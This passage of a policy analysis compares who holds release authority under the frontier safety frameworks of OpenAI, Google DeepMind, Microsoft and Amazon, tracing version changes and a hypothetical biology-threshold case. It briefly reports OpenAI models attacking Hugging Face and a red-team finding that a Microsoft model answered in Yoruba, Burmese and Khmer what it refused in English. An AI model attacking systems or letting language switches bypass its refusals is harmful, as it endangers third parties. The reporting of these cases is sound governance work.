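OpenAI then released the model in early September as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* calls it the company's first model at the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. In Version 2, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but Astra apparently reached it before the update. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework" for its new training practices.

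### What changed from the 2023 beta

OpenAI adopted the first version of its Preparedness Framework, labelled a beta, in December 2023. According to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, it created the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and a dedicated Preparedness team, and limited development and deployment based on a model's risk level.

The earlier version divided authority in much the same way. Leadership appointed the SAG's members, who were to bring varied perspectives and technical expertise. The chief executive or a designee made decisions by default, and the board could reverse them, as it still can under version 2.

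Under the beta version of the framework, the SAG was to send its reports to leadership and the board at the same time. Under Version 2, the SAG sends its recommendations to leadership, while the board's safety committee has "visibility into processes" and can require further reports. Directors are less able to use a power to reverse decisions if they must know to ask for the SAG's advice instead of receiving it automatically.

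The beta also constrained leadership more. OpenAI scored each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical after applying safeguards, and could release only models that scored medium or below. Version 2 dropped the two lower levels and replaced the score with the question of whether safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. OpenAI made this change because it considered it flawed to rerun capability tests on a model with its safeguards switched on, and preferred to examine each safeguard separately. The newer method may well give a better picture of the risk, but it also replaced a fixed threshold with a judgement, much as Anthropic's revisions did.

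The 2025 revision also removed the Preparedness team from the formal procedure. Appendix B has the SAG oversee the framework "in partnership with the safety organization leader" and gives no role to the team or its head. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as offering clearer guidance on how the company evaluates, governs and discloses, and the revised framework is clear about who decides.

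### The Frontier Governance Framework assigns responsibility to companies

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice. OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower threshold for the harms it covers than the Preparedness Framework does, similar to SB 53's.

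OpenAI's section on responsibility takes up less than a page. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53 in the United States. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the EU Code, and its board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. OpenAI refers the reader to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for more about "deployment governance".

Naming a legal entity is useful because a regulator can fine OpenAI OpCo and a court can give it orders. It has assets, and it will still exist when every manager involved in a release has moved on. But people consider the safety team's objections and decide whether a risk is worth taking on the company's behalf, and naming the company does not show which of them has that authority. If a model released against the SAG's advice contributed to a disaster, California would know at once which company to pursue. To find out who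 had approved the release, investigators would have to check Appendix B and then, if the chief executive had designated somebody, OpenAI's internal records.

The rest of the document does not fill the gap. OpenAI states that a model whose residual risk falls within acceptable levels "may be approved" for continued development, but does not name who approves it. It does promise to justify in writing why the risks are acceptable, informed by the SAG's recommendations "as available and appropriate". That is closer to a duty to give reasons than anything in Appendix B. The EU's AI Office might also learn, through the report that the Code requires, of a disagreement that the public never hears about. Even so, a justification can explain why a risk is acceptable without mentioning that the SAG disagreed.

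Relying on Appendix B causes two further problems, one of them legal. SB 53 binds OpenAI to follow the Frontier Governance Framework, which points to another document for "additional detail." That is weaker than adopting the other document's terms, so it is debatable whether OpenAI would violate the statute if leadership released a model without consulting the SAG.

The other problem is that the two documents cover different risks. The Frontier Governance Framework includes harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in elections. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework dropped persuasion from its scope, and its Appendix B directs the SAG to assess the three tracked categories. The two documents therefore leave unclear who is responsible for recommending for or against a model's release because of its power to manipulate.

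The published text is only a summary of what OpenAI prepares under the EU Code, and the full version may assign roles in more detail. Neither public document identifies the independent risk-monitoring executive whom the Code describes.

### The head of preparedness

Outsiders most often associate these decisions with the head of preparedness. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the preparedness team when OpenAI announced it in October 2023. OpenAI moved him to other research in July 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela succeeded him, but by July 2025 was running the company's recruiting. In December 2025 the chief executive, Sam Altman, advertised the vacancy at a salary of $555,000 plus shares, and in February 2026 he announced that Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked at Anthropic, would fill it.

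OpenAI reorganised its safety teams again that summer. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving and that OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice-president. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and had divided the team's work by subject among senior staff in other teams.

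OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson told Constantin that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. In both accounts, different people lead the different subjects, but the accounts differ on whether the team still exists. It is unconfirmed whether Scandinaro still held the title in December 2026.

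One way to judge a post's authority is by what has to stop when it is vacant. Under OpenAI's published rules, nothing has to stop when there is no head of preparedness. If the head of preparedness had to sign off on every High model, a vacancy would force OpenAI to appoint a deputy or delay its releases. The Preparedness Framework does not mention the post. The Frontier Governance Framework mentions it once, as one of seven entries in a list of those who may propose changes to that document.

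A good head of preparedness can still matter a great deal in practice, by deciding which dangers to test for, getting the tests finished before a launch date is fixed, and noticing when biology and cybersecurity results are more worrying together than apart. Without one, the tests may still run and the SAG may still meet, but the head's work depends on people with other jobs. The salary of half a million dollars suggests OpenAI thought this work was worth doing, but it never wrote down that the work must be complete, or that the head must agree, before it releases a model.

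### The test case at OpenAI

Suppose the test-case model crosses OpenAI's High threshold for biology seven days before release, because it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI had been preparing for such models since June 2025, so many of the necessary safeguards may already exist. If an earlier Safeguards Report fully covers the risks, the new model may not need a new one, and the safety team will have to show what is different this time.

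Suppose the SAG reads the Capabilities Report, finds that the model has crossed the threshold, and reviews the safeguards. The safety team wants four more weeks to test them, and the SAG can request further evaluation. The product head says the existing filters are enough. If the SAG sides with the safety team, its recommendation goes to the chief executive or their designee, who might be the product head.

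That person can grant the four weeks, grant one week, or release the model on schedule after concluding that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. If the SAG is still deliberating on day seven, leadership can decide without it. A release over the SAG's objection would leave a record of the SAG's reasoning, a summary that employees could request, and a public explanation that need not mention the objection. The board could reverse the decision, but OpenAI need not tell directors about it before the model is on sale.

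The safety team would have a much stronger case if the model had crossed the Critical threshold, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. Version 2's halt on further development would then apply. If OpenAI had not specified Critical-level safeguards for biology, a chief executive who disagreed with the SAG about residual risk could not release the model on day seven without contradicting the framework, unless OpenAI first specified those safeguards or changed the rule.

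## Google: councils named in the 2025 framework and absent from the 2026 governance section

Google publishes its framework through Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory. In the current version, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), the company promises not to release a model that has passed a threshold to outside users until "the appropriate governance function" has accepted the residual risk. The text does not identify this function further. The 2025 framework, published fourteen months earlier, named three councils.

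Google DeepMind lists four editions of the framework, from the first in May 2024 to version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, confirmed that version 3.1 was still the newest on 23 September. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed a new model against a type of threshold introduced in version 3.1, which suggests that it still applied then.

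### From three councils to none

Google's main thresholds are "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm. Each has an alert threshold set slightly below it to signal that a model may soon reach the critical level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google analyses the risk and draws up a response plan, usually centred on the safeguards it will apply.

In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), Google promised that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would review and approve this plan. It gave three examples: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks.) The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company was implementing the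 framework.

The power to approve a plan mattered because, as Google noted, a plan might put release or further development on hold. But Google introduced the councils with "such as" and joined them with "and/or", so any one of them could approve a plan, as could another body that Google considered appropriate.

Even after the plan was approved, a separate rule required a "corporate governance body" to find the model's safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, adequate before general release. The framework gave no examples of such a body this time, and an outsider could not tell whether the council that approved the plan would also judge the safety case.

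Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (September 2025) dropped the governance section and all three names, along with the approval of response plans and the sentence about putting work on hold. A "governance function" would now judge safety cases, and unnamed "corporate governance bodies" would review updates to the framework. The change from "body" to "function" made the promise even vaguer, because a body has members, while a function could be a department, a single manager or a step in a process.

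Version 2.0 required an approved safety case only before a public release without significant restrictions on use. Version 3.0 improved on this by extending the requirement to every release outside the company, and to large-scale internal use of models that had reached a critical level for AI research. However, it disclosed less about who would approve the safety cases.

Version 3.1 again has a governance section, which is three sentences long. Google states that it has a "well-established and comprehensive internal governance structure", that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", and that the structure includes legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures. The section names no council, committee or post.

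The second sentence closely resembles Measure 8.1 of the EU Code of Practice. The Code calls for a description of how the company allocates responsibility, but in its public text Google states only that it has allocated responsibility. Google may have given the EU's AI Office more detail.

| | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
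| Who approves the response plan | "Appropriate" bodies, with three councils as examples | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who must be satisfied before release | An unnamed "corporate governance body" | An unnamed "governance function" | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Which outside releases need this | General public release | All | All |
| Who reviews how Google follows the framework | The AGI Safety Council | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" |

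### The six questions

Google's governance function can block a release, because a model may be released "only after" the function finds the residual risk acceptable. Version 3.1 extended this requirement to a new, lower set of thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. Google does not identify who makes these decisions. It does not exclude people who run products from the governance function, or indicate whether the same people decide for every model.

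The safety reviewers are presumably advisers, but Google does not say whether an unfavourable review blocks a release. It promises a written residual risk assessment for any model past a threshold, plus a safety case at the critical levels, but does not promise to record objections or the reasons for overruling them. It is also unclear who above management can see or reverse a decision. The escalation procedures exist to "ensure appropriate oversight", but Google does not say who can start an escalation, where it leads or whether it ever reaches the board of its parent company, Alphabet.

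The framework partly answers the fifth question, about changing the rules. Google reviews the framework at least once a year, and the "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review any new version, though Google does not specify that they must approve it. Smaller changes may need less review. If Google judges that a model's risks are acceptable and its capabilities are still far from a critical level, the response plan can include updating the alert threshold. That may be sensible when a test proves too sensitive, but Google no longer promises that any council will approve response plans, so an outsider cannot tell who may change the threshold.

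Google promises to review its framework early if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its adherence to the framework has been "materially undermined". It does not say who receives reports of a breach or what happens as a result of a breach.

### Releases without a full capability assessment

Google normally tests a new frontier model against its thresholds before first releasing it outside the company. A footnote in version 3.1 allows an exception for "low-risk external deployments", such as access for a small number of trusted testers. For these deployments, Google may skip the full assessment if the governance function decides the residual risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold.

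The exception makes sense because outside experts often need access to a model to assess it, and they couldn't help if Google had to finish the assessment first. Google's standard is also fairly strict, since the governance function must in effect assume the worst about the model's capabilities and then ask whether this particular group can safely have it.

Google defines these deployments as small-scale, private releases to particular groups or organisations but gives no maximum number of users, so the boundary is unclear. A release to forty academic biologists would probably qualify, but it is less clear whether one to forty corporate customers with thousands of employees would. The framework leaves that judgement to Google, and probably to the same unnamed function that benefits from the flexibility.

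Restricted releases are now an important part of Google's practice. On 30 September 2026, Google announced that it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google published assessments against its critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, so it did not use the footnote to avoid testing the model altogether. The episode also shows Google is willing to hold back a finished model, whoever makes that decision.

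### The bodies Google describes elsewhere

Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, two months before version 3.1, gives the clearest account of who approves a release. Google wrote that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum reviews model launches and "approves model releases". Products built on a model, such as apps, go through separate reviews by risk experts and other launch forums. An AGI Futures Council, which includes Alphabet directors, advises on longer-term questions.

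*Taking a responsible path to AGI*, an April 2025 blog post by Dragan, Shah and colleagues, described two of the councils from version 2.0. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, led the AGI Safety Council, which analyses AGI risks and recommends safety measures. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, senior director of responsibility, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal review group. The two councils together evaluated AGI research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, the company's general ethical commitments.

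| Body | Chair, where Google has named one | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | Not named | Approves model releases (February 2026) |
| AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg (April 2025) | Recommends safety measures; an example of an approver of response plans in version 2.0 |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Lila Ibrahim and Helen King (April 2025) | Reviews work against the AI Principles; an example of an approver in version 2.0 |
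| Trust & Compliance Council | Not named | An example of an approver in version 2.0 |

In the blog post, the two DeepMind councils recommend, evaluate and advise. This is a weaker role than they had two months earlier in version 2.0 of the framework, which let them approve response plans. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a council can approve one kind of document and advise on everything else. But someone who read only the post would think the councils were just advisory.

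The Launch Review forum may well be the "appropriate governance function" of version 3.1, since both have to approve a model before release. But Google does not connect them, which matters because the progress report describes what Google was doing in February 2026, while the framework contains promises about what it will do.

If Google had abolished the forum in June and let a single vice-president approve releases, the February report would still have been accurate for February. Google would also have kept every promise in version 3.1, because the vice-president could count as a governance function, and it would not have had to tell anyone about the change. If version 3.1 had given the forum the power to approve releases, Google could not have made this change without publishing a new version or breaking its commitment.

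The distinction may also matter legally. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Google does not appear to have written a separate compliance document for SB 53, so Version 3.1, which does not mention the Launch Review forum, is probably the text that binds Google in California.

### Should Google have to name anyone?

In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, writing in a personal capacity, judged the update an improvement overall, especially its earlier thresholds and stronger security, but called the governance section "thin". The researcher said it left out who is responsible for which decisions, how escalation works, who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree. The researcher also noticed that the document now refers to "Google" where earlier versions had "Google DeepMind". That could mean that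 the whole company stands behind the commitments, but it also widens the range of places in the company where decisions could be made.

Google could reply that a company of its size reorganises constantly and cannot rewrite its safety framework each time. Its restructuring in the summer of 2026 would support that reply. In *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, Nolan (2026) reported on 5 August that Hassabis was leaving the post amid a major restructuring. According to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), he became a chairman with a strategic role, and Google concentrated its AI leadership in California under Koray Kavukcuoglu. It is unconfirmed whether Legg, Ibrahim and King still lead their councils.

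A framework that required Hassabis's signature would have needed an amendment within four months. If a framework lets only a defunct council approve a safety case, staff must either stop work for no good reason or get used to ignoring the rule. Limiting legal exposure might be another reason not to name people or councils.

This is a good argument against naming individuals but a weaker one against naming bodies. Version 2.0 was already flexible enough, because "such as" let Google replace any of the three councils without breaking its commitment. Google could also define the decision-maker by its powers and independence, for example as a committee whose members do not run products and whose refusal blocks a release until a named superior overrules it. That rule would survive most reorganisations, as would a rule about what happens when teams disagree.

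Outsiders also especially need to know who holds authority when a company reorganises. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in August that Google was moving a responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind and into the part of the company that handles public policy and lobbying. Some insiders feared that the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks in new models. If the team had a say in approving releases, the move could change who influences those decisions, but under version 3.1 nobody outside Google can tell whether the team had one.

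### The test case at Google

Suppose the test-case model appears to have crossed Google's biological threshold seven days before release. If the staff had only the framework to go on, they might first dispute which threshold it had crossed. Google has a critical level and a tracked level, both concerning help for people with low to medium resources. They differ mainly in whether the resulting harm would be "severe" or merely "significant", and the GovAI researcher points out that Google doesn't explain how to tell these apart in practice. The safety team has a stronger position at the critical level, because only that level requires a safety case.

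If the model is at the critical level and the safety case is unfinished on day seven, the release should wait. If the safety case is ready, the governance function must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The product head can point out that rivals already offer similar models with weaker safeguards, which Google lists as a relevant consideration. The safety team can reply that its tests have not yet shown that the safeguards withstand determined attack. The safety team presumably knows where to send its request for four more weeks, but the public doesn't know who will decide on it, whether the product head has a vote, or who could hear an appeal.

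As a compromise, the governance function could approve access for a few vetted customers and delay the public release, since Google treats small, private releases as less risky. Google's staff could keep using the model in the meantime, because the rule on reducing the risk of biological misuse applies only to releases outside the company.

Judging by Google's other documents, the safety team would probably ask the Launch Review forum, which approves model releases, to withhold approval for four weeks. The AGI Safety Council might recommend a delay, and the Responsibility and Safety Council might examine the launch against the AI Principles. Even if the forum approved the model, the separate reviews of Google's apps could keep it out of a particular product.

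But knowing the forum's name does not settle the dispute, because Google's description leaves out the forum's members, how it resolves a split, and whether a safety objection carries more weight than a commercial one. If the forum approved the release on day seven, the safety team could use the escalation procedures in version 3.1, but neither that text nor the progress report identifies who would receive the escalation. If Google had released the model without consulting the forum, the safety team could complain that the company had departed from its usual practice, but that alone would not show that Google had broken the framework.

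## Microsoft and Amazon: frontier decisions placed inside existing company governance

Microsoft and Amazon had reviewed and launched software long before either wrote a frontier safety framework, and both fitted the new rules into their existing governance. At Microsoft, the "Executive Officers" responsible for the company's AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision on a dangerous model. At Amazon, "senior leadership" must approve the safeguards and review the evidence that they work, but Amazon does not specify who then decides whether to launch.

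### Microsoft's path to a release

The current version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) dates from February 2026, a year after the first. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), published on 1 September, still linked to it.

Microsoft first runs general benchmarks, in areas such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, as an early warning. A model that shows frontier capabilities then gets a "deeper capability assessment", in which testers try to draw out its full ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, or to work autonomously. Microsoft rates the model low, medium, high or critical for each risk. It may deploy a low or medium model under its ordinary responsible AI rules. A high or critical model needs further review and mitigations, and Microsoft must then test it again to confirm that the rating has fallen to medium or below.

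The executive officers receive both sets of results and a recommendation. The recommendation must include arguments that the risk is now low or medium, that the model's marginal benefits outweigh any residual risk, and that the mitigations and documentation allow a secure and trustworthy deployment. The officers or their delegates "make the final decision on whether to approve the recommendation". They must also judge whether the staff who prepared it made a good-faith attempt to find the model's full capabilities and reduce the risks.

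This path is thin in some respects, but Microsoft is fairly specific about the case for release and says that a class of executives makes the decision, whereas Google refers only to an "appropriate governance function". The good-faith duty is also useful, because an officer who approved a release after a hurried evaluation could not simply blame the evaluators.

Microsoft does not define "Executive Officers", name those responsible for the AI governance programme or explain what happens if two of them disagree. The likely decision-makers are Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, who lead its Responsible AI Council. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) traces adherence to the company's AI principles up to the chief executive, Satya Nadella. But Microsoft does not link any of these people to the release decision.

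The words "or their delegates" weaken the rule further. Microsoft sets no minimum rank for a delegate and does not exclude people who run products, so the delegate could be a vice-president who is waiting to use the model in a product. Delegation is normal in a company this size and harmless for a minor update, but for a model that scored high on biological weapons, it could remove the rule's main strength, which is that a very senior person has to decide.

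Microsoft also does not specify who carries out two earlier steps, scoring the model and writing the recommendation. The choice between a medium and a high score determines whether the model needs further review. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) complained that even the fuller frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack "clear decision authority", a complaint that also applies to Microsoft's.

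### What changed in February 2026

Microsoft kept the wording of its decision rule from the February 2025 version, including the officers, the delegates and the three-part case. Most of the changes concern which models enter the process and how often Microsoft checks them.

| | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models that Microsoft screens | Those it expects may have frontier capabilities or is optimising for them, and any pre-trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those covered by frontier AI laws, such as the EU's, California's and New York's, and those it has substantially fine-tuned |
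| When it repeats the deeper assessment | At least every six months | When a deployed model's risk profile materially changes |
| Who decides whether to involve outside testers | Not stated | Internal experts independent of the model's developers |
| Dangers it tracks | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy | Adds loss of control and harmful manipulation, without thresholds so far |
| How often it reviews the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |
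| Who makes the final decision | Executive officers or their delegates | Executive officers or their delegates |

The new rule on outside testers is an improvement, because a development team close to a deadline has a reason not to invite them. But Microsoft no longer promises to repeat the deeper assessment twice a year. In the Transparency Report, Microsoft wrote that the 2026 changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". If so, it may still repeat the assessments that often, but outsiders can no longer hold it to that.

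The change in scope could matter more, because the executive officers have no role until someone finds that the framework covers a model. In 2025 coverage depended partly on what Microsoft expected the model to be able to do, whereas it now depends largely on legal definitions.

MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model, may have fallen outside those definitions. It was one of seven in-house models that Microsoft announced in June 2026, when Suleyman (2026) wrote in *Building a hill-climbing machine* that the company was building "a superintelligence lab". Microsoft AI's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), gives 34.7 billion active parameters and about 33.6 trillion training tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, that is roughly 7 × 10^24 operations. The threshold in California's law is 10^26, and the EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25. The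 estimate is inconclusive because it leaves out reinforcement learning, which would add to the total.

Microsoft AI wrote that structured tests for dangerous capabilities were "out of scope for this release". Its *MAI-thinking-1 model card* does not give a risk classification or identify who approved the release. If the framework applied, Microsoft had promised to publish the classification.

### The offices behind Microsoft's framework

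Much of the work that precedes the officers' decision follows the Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's internal rulebook for AI since 2019. Microsoft restructured the Standard in the year to mid-2026. A Developer Chapter covers the models, platforms and applications that Microsoft builds, and a new Deployer Chapter covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft uses or offers. Core requirements apply to every product of a given type, and extra "scenario" requirements apply to special cases such as frontier models. Microsoft designed the Standard so that teams that follow it also meet the frontier framework's expectations.

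Several offices apply these rules, and their titles are a poor guide to their powers over a frontier release.

| Office | Main work | Stated power over a frontier release |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Responsible AI | Advises teams, defines roles and runs the review of sensitive uses | Can set requirements if the release counts as a sensitive use |
| Chief Responsible AI Officer, Natasha Crampton | Reviews changes to the frontier framework before Microsoft adopts them | None |
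| Responsible AI Council | Oversees company-wide progress every quarter | None |
| Responsible AI corporate vice-presidents | Answer for how their own divisions follow the rules, and sit on the Council | None |
| AI Red Team | Attacks high-risk models and products, independently of the teams that build them | None, but supplies evidence |
| Executive officers or their delegates | Receive the assessments and the recommendation | Final decision |

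The only role the framework assigns Crampton is reviewing updates to it. Her title suggests that she also approves risky models, and she may do so as an executive officer or as a delegate.

Microsoft's central pre-release review handled nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. Employees answer a short set of factual questions about what they are building, and an automated system directs them to the relevant requirements.

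The Office of Responsible AI gives closer attention to "sensitive uses", and reviewed more than 450 of them in the same year. These are products whose foreseeable use or misuse could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would presumably meet the injury test. The reviewers have real influence. Microsoft explained in its 2025 report that a review ends in requirements for that product, which often go beyond the Standard. Microsoft does not explain how those requirements relate to the executive officers' decision, or whether an officer could waive them.

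### Amazon's path to a release

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (February 2025) is shorter, and its implementation rules take up four bullet points. Amazon promised to revisit it at least annually, but it is unconfirmed whether a newer version has replaced it.

Amazon sets one threshold for each of three dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and the automation of AI research. Before deployment, it tests the most a model can do, and then whether the safeguards are adequate. If the model crosses a threshold, three things should happen.

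1. The evaluation team reports the result to senior leadership, addressing the report to the senior vice-president for the team that developed the model, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel.
2. Senior leadership reviews the plan for safeguards, including how Amazon will measure them, and approves the safeguards before deployment.
3. Senior leadership reviews the results of the safeguards tests "as part of a go/no-go decision".

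Amazon's reporting rule is clear and identifies recipients more precisely than Microsoft's does. Two of the three recipients have jobs that don't depend on launching the model, but the third, the senior vice-president, is the executive with the most reason to want it released. Amazon does not state whether these three are the "senior leadership" that approves the safeguards, or whether all of them must agree.

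Amazon's leaders can clearly stop a deployment by withholding approval of the safeguards. Once they have approved the safeguards, Amazon's text does not settle who makes the final go/no-go decision. The leaders who review the test results may make it themselves, or they may pass their views to whoever runs the launch.

Amazon promises to review the framework's evaluation results during its ordinary "launch processes", but does not say who will review them. It also includes the framework in a company-wide responsible AI programme, which gives the rest of Amazon "visibility" into whether teams follow it. Staff elsewhere may therefore learn that a team has departed from the framework, but Amazon does not give them the power to stop that team.

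Amazon's framework describes the link to security in more detail. Threshold reports go to the Chief Security Officer, and an appendix sets out the company's existing security practices. Staff who build and run its data centres cannot access the software that runs there, engineers have no privileged access to services outside their own work, and some sensitive operations require two people. These rules guard against one person's mistake or bad motive. Amazon could apply the same idea to releases by requiring the Chief Security Officer's approval as well as the senior vice-president's, but its framework does not.

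Amazon has used the framework on Nova Premier, which it described as its most capable multimodal model. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues assessed the model in all three areas in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon’s Nova Premier*. They work for a group called Amazon Nova Responsible AI, so they seem to have been close to the model's developers. That probably helped them understand the model, but it makes the reports to security and legal staff more important.

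It is unconfirmed whether Amazon has put any open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, through the same process. The framework covers frontier models developed by Amazon and makes no exception for open-weight models, but some of its safeguards would work poorly for such models. For example, Amazon's filters on prompts and answers don't protect a copy running on someone else's computer. The go/no-go decision matters most for these models because Amazon also can't withdraw the copies if it discovers a problem later.

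### The case for and against embedding

The main benefit of placing frontier decisions inside existing governance is that the staff are already there. According to Microsoft, more than 540 of its employees worked on responsible AI by early 2025, over half of them full time. Its AI Red Team had existed since 2018. Microsoft also subjects its framework to internal audit and board oversight. A young AI company would have to create all of this, probably while also trying to release models.

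The testing of MAI-Thinking-1 offers some evidence that experienced reviewers help. Microsoft AI's own testers worked mainly in English. The AI Red Team and outside vendors then tested the model independently and found that in less widely supported languages, including Yoruba, Burmese and Khmer, it gave answers that it reliably refused to give in English. The developers added training data in the affected languages and closed a significant part of the gap.

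Yet the same release illustrates the main danger, which is that a company can run a busy and competent review programme without asking how much its model would help a real attacker. Microsoft's reviewers were good at finding ways round the model's refusals, but the independent testing did not include structured tests of dangerous capabilities. A company needs both kinds of evidence to judge whether a model has reached a biological threshold.

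The volume of reviews adds to the risk. Nearly 2,500 in a year is about ten every working day, and almost all must concern products that could not cause a catastrophe. Sorting them by questionnaire makes sense, and Microsoft has added quality checks, but a wrong answer could lead to an unusual model getting only an ordinary review. Reviewers may also get used to finding conditions under which a product can go ahead. That habit is right for a health chatbot, but it could make them slow to conclude that a model should not be released at all.

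Placing frontier decisions inside existing governance also spreads responsibility. If Microsoft released a model that later contributed to an attack, the people who scored it, whoever wrote the recommendation, the division's vice-president, the sensitive-use reviewers and the delegate who approved the release could each blame somebody else. The finance practitioners FMSB consulted thought that problems tend to recur when responsibility is spread this way.

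Outsiders also have a harder job, because to follow a model through Microsoft they need the framework for the final decision, the Transparency Report for the Standard and the Council, and the 2025 report to the OECD for the vice-presidents' duties. As at Google, only the framework contains commitments, and the other two mostly describe past practice. A second document may help less at Amazon. In its own report to the OECD, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Amazon answers a question about security partly by referring readers back to the appendix of its safety framework.

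On balance, using existing company governance works well for organising the testing but not for assigning the final decision. Both companies could fix this with fairly small changes. Microsoft could list the responsible executive officers by job title and forbid them to delegate the decision when a model scores high or critical before mitigation. Amazon could name the person who makes the go/no-go decision. Neither company would need a new department, and the existing reviewers could continue to supply the evidence.

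### When another developer made the model

Microsoft and Amazon also sell access to other companies' models through their cloud services. The developer decides whether to release such a model, and Microsoft or Amazon, as the host, decides whether to offer it. The two companies' frameworks largely do not cover the host's decision.

Microsoft's framework applies to another developer's model only if Microsoft "substantially" fine-tunes it, using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 10^26 operations, Microsoft could fine-tune it with 3 × 10^25 more, and that fine-tuning would not bring the model under the framework.

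This is a reasonable way to detect large gains in capability but a poor way to detect damage to safeguards. Amazon acknowledges in its framework that malicious customers could fine-tune a model to undermine its safety training, and this would not necessarily take much computing power.

Microsoft's broader governance still applies when it builds a product on another company's model. Copilot Voice, a spoken version of its assistant launched in 2024, used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Microsoft treated it as a sensitive use, and red teams attacked both GPT-4o and the finished product. The product team then added a mechanism to block speech that differed too much from the available voices, so that the assistant would not mimic a real person. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft’s 2025 Responsible AI Report Shows Deeper Governance and Global Reach* reported that Microsoft had also tightened its checks before deploying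 major models, especially in the service through which it sells OpenAI's models. Microsoft and OpenAI have also had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review releases.

The new Deployer Chapter covers other companies' applications, not the models themselves, so it does not fill the gap. For those applications, Microsoft requires teams to document the residual risk, as appropriate, and their reasons for going ahead.

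Amazon's framework covers only models that Amazon developed. If Anthropic approved a new Claude model for release, Amazon's senior leadership would have no duty under the framework to review it before Amazon offered it to cloud customers. Amazon may well check such models in other ways, but the framework does not assign responsibility for deciding whether to offer them. A host that relies on the developer's judgement is also exposed to the weaknesses of the developer's framework, including any doubt about who was entitled to approve the release.

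### The test case at Microsoft and Amazon

At both companies, whether the safety team gets its four-week delay depends on several phrases that leave room for interpretation.

| Company | Step | Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Using outside testers | "appropriate to the risk profile" | How much outside testing this model needs |
| Microsoft | Receiving the assessments | "or their delegates" | Whether any executive officer sees them |
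| Microsoft | Checking that staff acted in good faith | "or their delegates" | Whether a delegate would be judging close colleagues |
| Microsoft | Making the final decision | "or their delegates" | The delegate's rank and independence |
| Microsoft | Releasing to trusted users first | "as appropriate" | Who can choose this compromise |
| Amazon | Receiving the result | "senior leadership" | Little, because Amazon names three recipients |
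| Amazon | Approving the safeguards | "senior leadership" | Which leaders, and whether they must agree |
| Amazon | Judging the safeguards | "appropriately mitigate" | How much risk may remain |
| Amazon | Making the go/no-go decision | "senior leadership" | Whether the leaders who review the evidence also decide |

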